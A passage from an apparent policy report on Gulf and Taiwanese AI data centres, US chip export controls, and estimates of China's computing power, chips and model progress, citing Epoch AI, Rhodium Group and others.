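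Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, under which foreign companies held exclusive rights to land in oil-producing states. The comparison is partly encouraging for the Gulf, because its governments later took control of their oil. But Yew and colleagues also note that oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. A government that nationalised an oilfield still had the oil, but one that seized a data centre would have chips that were losing value and no reliable way to replace them.

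Building more data centres can deepen a country's dependence on the United States. A government that rents computing power can let the contract end, but the owner of a half-filled campus needs more chips to earn back what it has spent. G42 also gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips, so it has fewer alternatives.

The argument for independence is more convincing as protection against a broken cable or a local shortage than against a US government decision. The United States controls the Gulf states' supply of new chips, has authority over many of the operators there and can withdraw the leading models. Taiwan has more freedom to choose its chips and operators, but a local data centre would not have kept Fable running there in June 2026 either.

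Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI developers combine several protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, local control over running the models, and open-weight models as a reserve. Guarantees may not reassure even close allies. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars. The Gulf states plan to spend more than that on AI data centres, but most of the money would go on American chips.

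## How do these projects affect China?

The Gulf and Taiwanese projects have changed little for China so far, because US controls already kept the same chips from Chinese buyers before anyone announced a campus in Abu Dhabi. Chinese AI developers stand to lose more from the November 2026 rule on the chips they rent abroad. The Gulf could matter more by 2030 if its campuses add to the computing power that American companies control and leave Chinese suppliers with fewer customers in the region.

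### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same data. China's share is larger by number of chips, at 18%, so the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

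Epoch AI can work mainly from customs records because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. But smugglers misreport their shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. The smuggled amount could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is also uncertain. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

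The newsletter ChinaTalk approached the question from two sides. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies have obtained, by whatever route. A companion article works backwards from what they do with the chips. It estimates that serving China's users and training its models takes at least 558,000 H100s, including a training cluster of 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that the country uses only 20% of its total capacity at any time, because many chips are in reserve, in transit or idle between jobs:

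558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

This result depends heavily on the 20% figure, which comes partly from conversations with people in the field. If China used 40% of its capacity, the same calculation would give 1.4 million.

Even the higher estimate is small by American standards. Broadcom, an Nvidia competitor that helps Google produce its own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 70% of China's estimated stock. Individual Chinese sites are smaller too. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

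### Does the Gulf widen the gap?

At 8-bit precision, a GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The 70,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 are therefore equal to about 177,000 H100s, or 6% of China's stock. The chips for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be equal to between 160,000 and 250,000 H100s.

The long-term plans are much larger. If the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar installed all the chips that their planned sites and allowances permit, they would have the equivalent of 7 to 8 million H100s, well over twice what China has now. But China will keep adding chips meanwhile. If its stock doubled only every two years, it would reach about 11 million by late 2030. Most of the planned Gulf capacity also has no firm contracts yet.

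As long as chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, the Gulf projects mostly move American computing power abroad instead of adding to it. Estimates of the American lead over China in computing power usually count chips by the country they are in, so sending a chip to Abu Dhabi instead of Texas makes the lead look slightly smaller, even if OpenAI uses the chip either way.

The Gulf could widen America's lead over China later, once American companies have more chips than they can power at home. Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of AI data centres, but could delay new ones and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Computing capacity in the Gulf is therefore a less secure part of the American lead than the same capacity in Texas would be.

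US policy on China itself makes a much larger difference. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the second, the US government enforces strict limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s for China. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be under each policy.

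| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

The research firm thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either. Its figures also suggest that decisions about campuses in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh matter less for China than how strict the controls are. Strict controls would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times, while the first phase in Abu Dhabi is less than a tenth of China's present stock.

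### What Chinese developers lose without rented chips

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, depends heavily on foreign data centres. It rents the chips it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that the company expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas access. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, could arrive as late as mid-2027.

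That is the worst case, because the November rule requires licences for large rentals but doesn't ban them, and it doesn't cover small rentals. Moonshot could also move some work to data centres in China if it can find enough chips there. The company has also looked for Nvidia capacity in Europe, mainly to run its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The new limit applies in Europe too.

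Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has a similar problem. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. But the model was already behind schedule when the rule took effect on 19 November, so the rule cannot explain most of that earlier delay. The same source blamed it partly on American measures against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one), which OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing.

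Large Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Alibaba has more alternatives than a start-up because it runs a large cloud business in China.

Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* in August that, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the US government began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60%. This is an estimate of how large the rentals could be, not a count of actual contracts. If the true figure is close to 60%, the rule will hurt Chinese companies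 far more than anything that has happened in the Gulf.

Data centres in Asia have started approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A 7% drop would be expected when a group of large customers leaves the market, though it could have other causes, such as the arrival of newer chips. The freed capacity also gives the Gulf some competition, because an American company that needs capacity abroad may find it in Malaysia without waiting for a new building in Abu Dhabi.

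Chinese developers are short of both money and chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the start-ups' shortage of computing power to a lack of capital as well as to export controls. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without export controls, most Chinese developers could not afford clusters as large as the leading American ones.

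### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are closer to the best American models than the difference in computing power suggests. Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, estimates that the American lead was three to six months and is now stretching to nine. These estimates are rough because a model can nearly match its rivals on one task and fail badly on another.

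Judging by partial progress, China is close behind the United States, but in July it was still far behind on the hardest steps. In the simulated network attack described earlier, for example, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the leading American models on average, but it completed the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the strongest of them succeeded six or seven times. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's overall score on that benchmark was 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model.

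One reason Chinese models are close to American ones is that copying a method is easier than discovering it. Chinese developers can learn from published research and, until recently, could distil American models fairly easily. They have also worked on using fewer chips. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, which it released in November, matches models of two to three trillion weights with only 750 billion. If independent tests confirm this, good design can make up for some of the chips China lacks.

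Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose a Chinese developer's new model is four months behind the best American one when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it grows to 16 and averages ten. Moonshot's users would notice the difference, but the company could still compete.

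People who want strict controls argue that the number of chips will matter more over time. One version of the argument, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, is that more chips let a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Benchmark scores measure only some of these advantages. A Chinese model can do well in a test and still be slow or expensive for millions of people to use if its developer cannot get enough chips to run it.

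Rhodium Group describes a deeper disagreement about AI systems that help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). If this soon becomes fast enough, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe this may happen, so they want to limit China's computing power now. Jensen Huang and others in the industry see AI-assisted research as a normal step in development. They think a nine-month lead is a commercial advantage that can disappear, and that Washington gains more by keeping China dependent on American chips.

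The Gulf matters more in the first case, because any chip that American developers can use soon would be valuable. But the chips would have to be running in time, and Abu Dhabi's full gigawatt is not due until 2028, so the clusters already running in America would matter far more than the Gulf's.

### How good are Chinese chips, and how many are there?

Huawei is China's leading chip designer, and Cambricon is its best-known domestic rival. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, is still less powerful than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

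Chinese companies also make far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress calculated that the January 2026 rule on H200s could allow up to a million of them into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. China's own production would then equal roughly 250,000 H200s. By that measure, the chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in a single day had about 70% of the computing power that China could produce in a year.

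China is weaker at some stages of chipmaking than at others. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. It cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment, so it cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, but it can probably make enough processors for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' 2025 report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced production would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need no more than 20,000 a month to make its processors in very large numbers.

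High-bandwidth memory is the harder problem. An AI processor without it spends much of its time waiting for data. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes this memory in large volumes. Huawei ships chips with what it calls its own memory, but it has not said who makes that memory. The US controls of December 2024 restrict supplies from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, largely because Nvidia's is growing quickly.

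Huawei plans to work around its manufacturing limits by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This could give its chips the density of a more advanced factory's without that factory's equipment. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier, and to make them with a much denser process. Epoch AI concludes that China will not close the gap this decade, even if Huawei and the Chinese memory companies meet all their targets.

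Within China, domestic chips are taking over. Deng (2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the market for AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Some analysts expect Chinese designs to supply 90% of domestic demand (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

Chinese chipmakers can have a 90% share of their home market even if Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia can hardly sell in China, so local companies will have most of the market without making enough chips to meet demand. The share also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is weak evidence of which hardware their best models depend on.

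Beijing has encouraged the switch to Chinese chips, partly by restricting purchases of H200s. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and to remove any foreign ones from sites in the early stages of construction. Developers need time to adapt their software, but they can reuse that work for every later model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

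### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gave America time but pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and methods. Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion in September. Huang used the same reasoning to warn that tighter controls would speed up China's independence.

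There is good evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's products and software while they could get them, but a company that cannot buy Nvidia's H100 has a strong reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips. Revenue from those customers helps Huawei and Cambricon pay for better designs.

There is much less evidence that the controls have helped China catch up. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment restrict what Chinese factories can make, however strong demand is. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's, whereas it should be gaining if the controls were backfiring. Beijing also wanted domestic chips for its own reasons. It has subsidised its chip industry since long before 2022, and it held back purchases of H200s after Washington offered to license them. Selling more American chips might therefore not have stopped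 the push for independence.

Critics argue that strict controls are self-defeating because they lead China to expand its chip production quickly, while a deal would lead it to relax and expand slowly. If they are right, Rhodium Group's figures imply that the United States would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027 under strict controls and only 7 times under a deal. In 2030 it would have five times under either policy. China's faster expansion would therefore cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but not reverse it. The critics' case is stronger after 2030, because China would no longer be open to American pressure once it had a working chip industry of its own.

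The Gulf projects have little effect on Huawei's incentive to improve its chips. That incentive comes from Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, and they would still be unable to buy them if Humain had never received a licence.

### Chinese suppliers and models in the Gulf

Huawei has tried to sell AI chips in the region. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand Ascend 910Bs, an older model, but had not yet completed any deals. Four months later, Washington approved the sale of 70,000 far more powerful chips to two Gulf companies. The few thousand older chips Huawei offered would not have been a serious alternative for a gigawatt campus.

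US export approvals clearly displaced Huawei at G42, which gave up Chinese hardware to get Nvidia's. It is harder to show that they displaced large orders for Huawei's AI chips elsewhere, because Huawei had few to spare. Chinese customers want more than it can make, and Beijing would be unlikely to welcome large exports while its own developers are short of chips. Even before the approvals, Richardson and colleagues found no AI investment outside the United States with a Chinese operator.

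Supporters of the Gulf deals focus more on the 2030s. CNAS recommended in 2025 that the United States use technology partnerships to draw undecided states closer. A data centre operator that has trained its engineers on Nvidia's software would find it expensive to switch later, so an early sale can keep Huawei out for years. The Middle East Institute hopes that countries in East Africa and South Asia will join on similar terms.

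Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) doubts that governments will give up their independence so readily for technology that Washington controls. The Gulf evidence is mixed. The UAE accepted strict conditions when it wanted chips that nobody else could supply. But Gulf states have kept their Chinese telecoms networks and cloud services. If Huawei makes a good enough chip in large numbers, Humain would have a reason to consider buying it.

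Gulf companies have adopted Chinese models more easily than Chinese chips. G42 removed Huawei's equipment to satisfy the US government, but in September 2025 it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco, a future shareholder in Humain, said early in 2025 that it was running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its own data centre.

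The benefit to China is modest, because anyone can download an open-weight model and the developer often earns nothing from it. But engineers get used to Chinese models, write software around them and may later pay for a related service. Chinese developers also gain a reputation abroad that helps them find customers and staff.

American chip approvals do little to prevent this, and American policy on models may encourage it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 gave customers everywhere a reason to prefer a model they could download. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that open-weight models are more exposed to politics than people assume. Washington could, for example, grant a future chip licence only if the buyer runs no Chinese models, although it has not announced such a condition.

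### How might Beijing respond?

Beijing says that American chip restrictions threaten global supply chains, and said so again in July 2026, when Congress was working on its three chip bills. It has responded to the controls by buying fewer American chips and restricting its own exports.

Minerals give China the most leverage. It processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and has required licences to export several of them since 2025. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that, as a result, each side can now use export controls to hurt the other, which may have long-term consequences for civilian industry and arms manufacturers. Licensing lets Beijing slow shipments without announcing a ban and speed them up again after a concession.

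The threat of Chinese retaliation already influences American decisions, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep Washington from enforcing its controls as strictly as it could. But it did not stop the Bureau of Industry and Security from publishing the rule on rented chips just days before Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

China is the UAE's largest trading partner and one of the main buyers of Gulf oil. Chinese companies also make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, which a partly solar-powered data-centre campus will need. Restricting any of this trade would hurt Emirati projects, but it would also deprive Chinese exporters of a good market and give Gulf governments another reason to rely on Washington. Beijing would probably gain more by offering open-weight models, cheap energy equipment and eventually Ascend chips than by making threats.

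China has already put some economic pressure on Taiwan. In July 2025, a month after Taiwan placed Huawei and SMIC on its export control list, Beijing banned exports of goods with possible military uses to eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly in the defence industry. The ban had little to do with AI data centres, and Taiwan's are too small to give Beijing much reason to single them out.

A blockade of Taiwan or an attack on it could stop the production of nearly all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a disruption in the supply of semiconductors, because so much of its industry builds products that contain them. This gives Beijing a strong reason to keep trade with Taiwan going. In AI, however, China already has to do without most of TSMC's best chips, while almost every planned data centre in Texas and Abu Dhabi depends on them.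 Washington and its Gulf partners would therefore lose more from a halt in shipments as they build more data centres.
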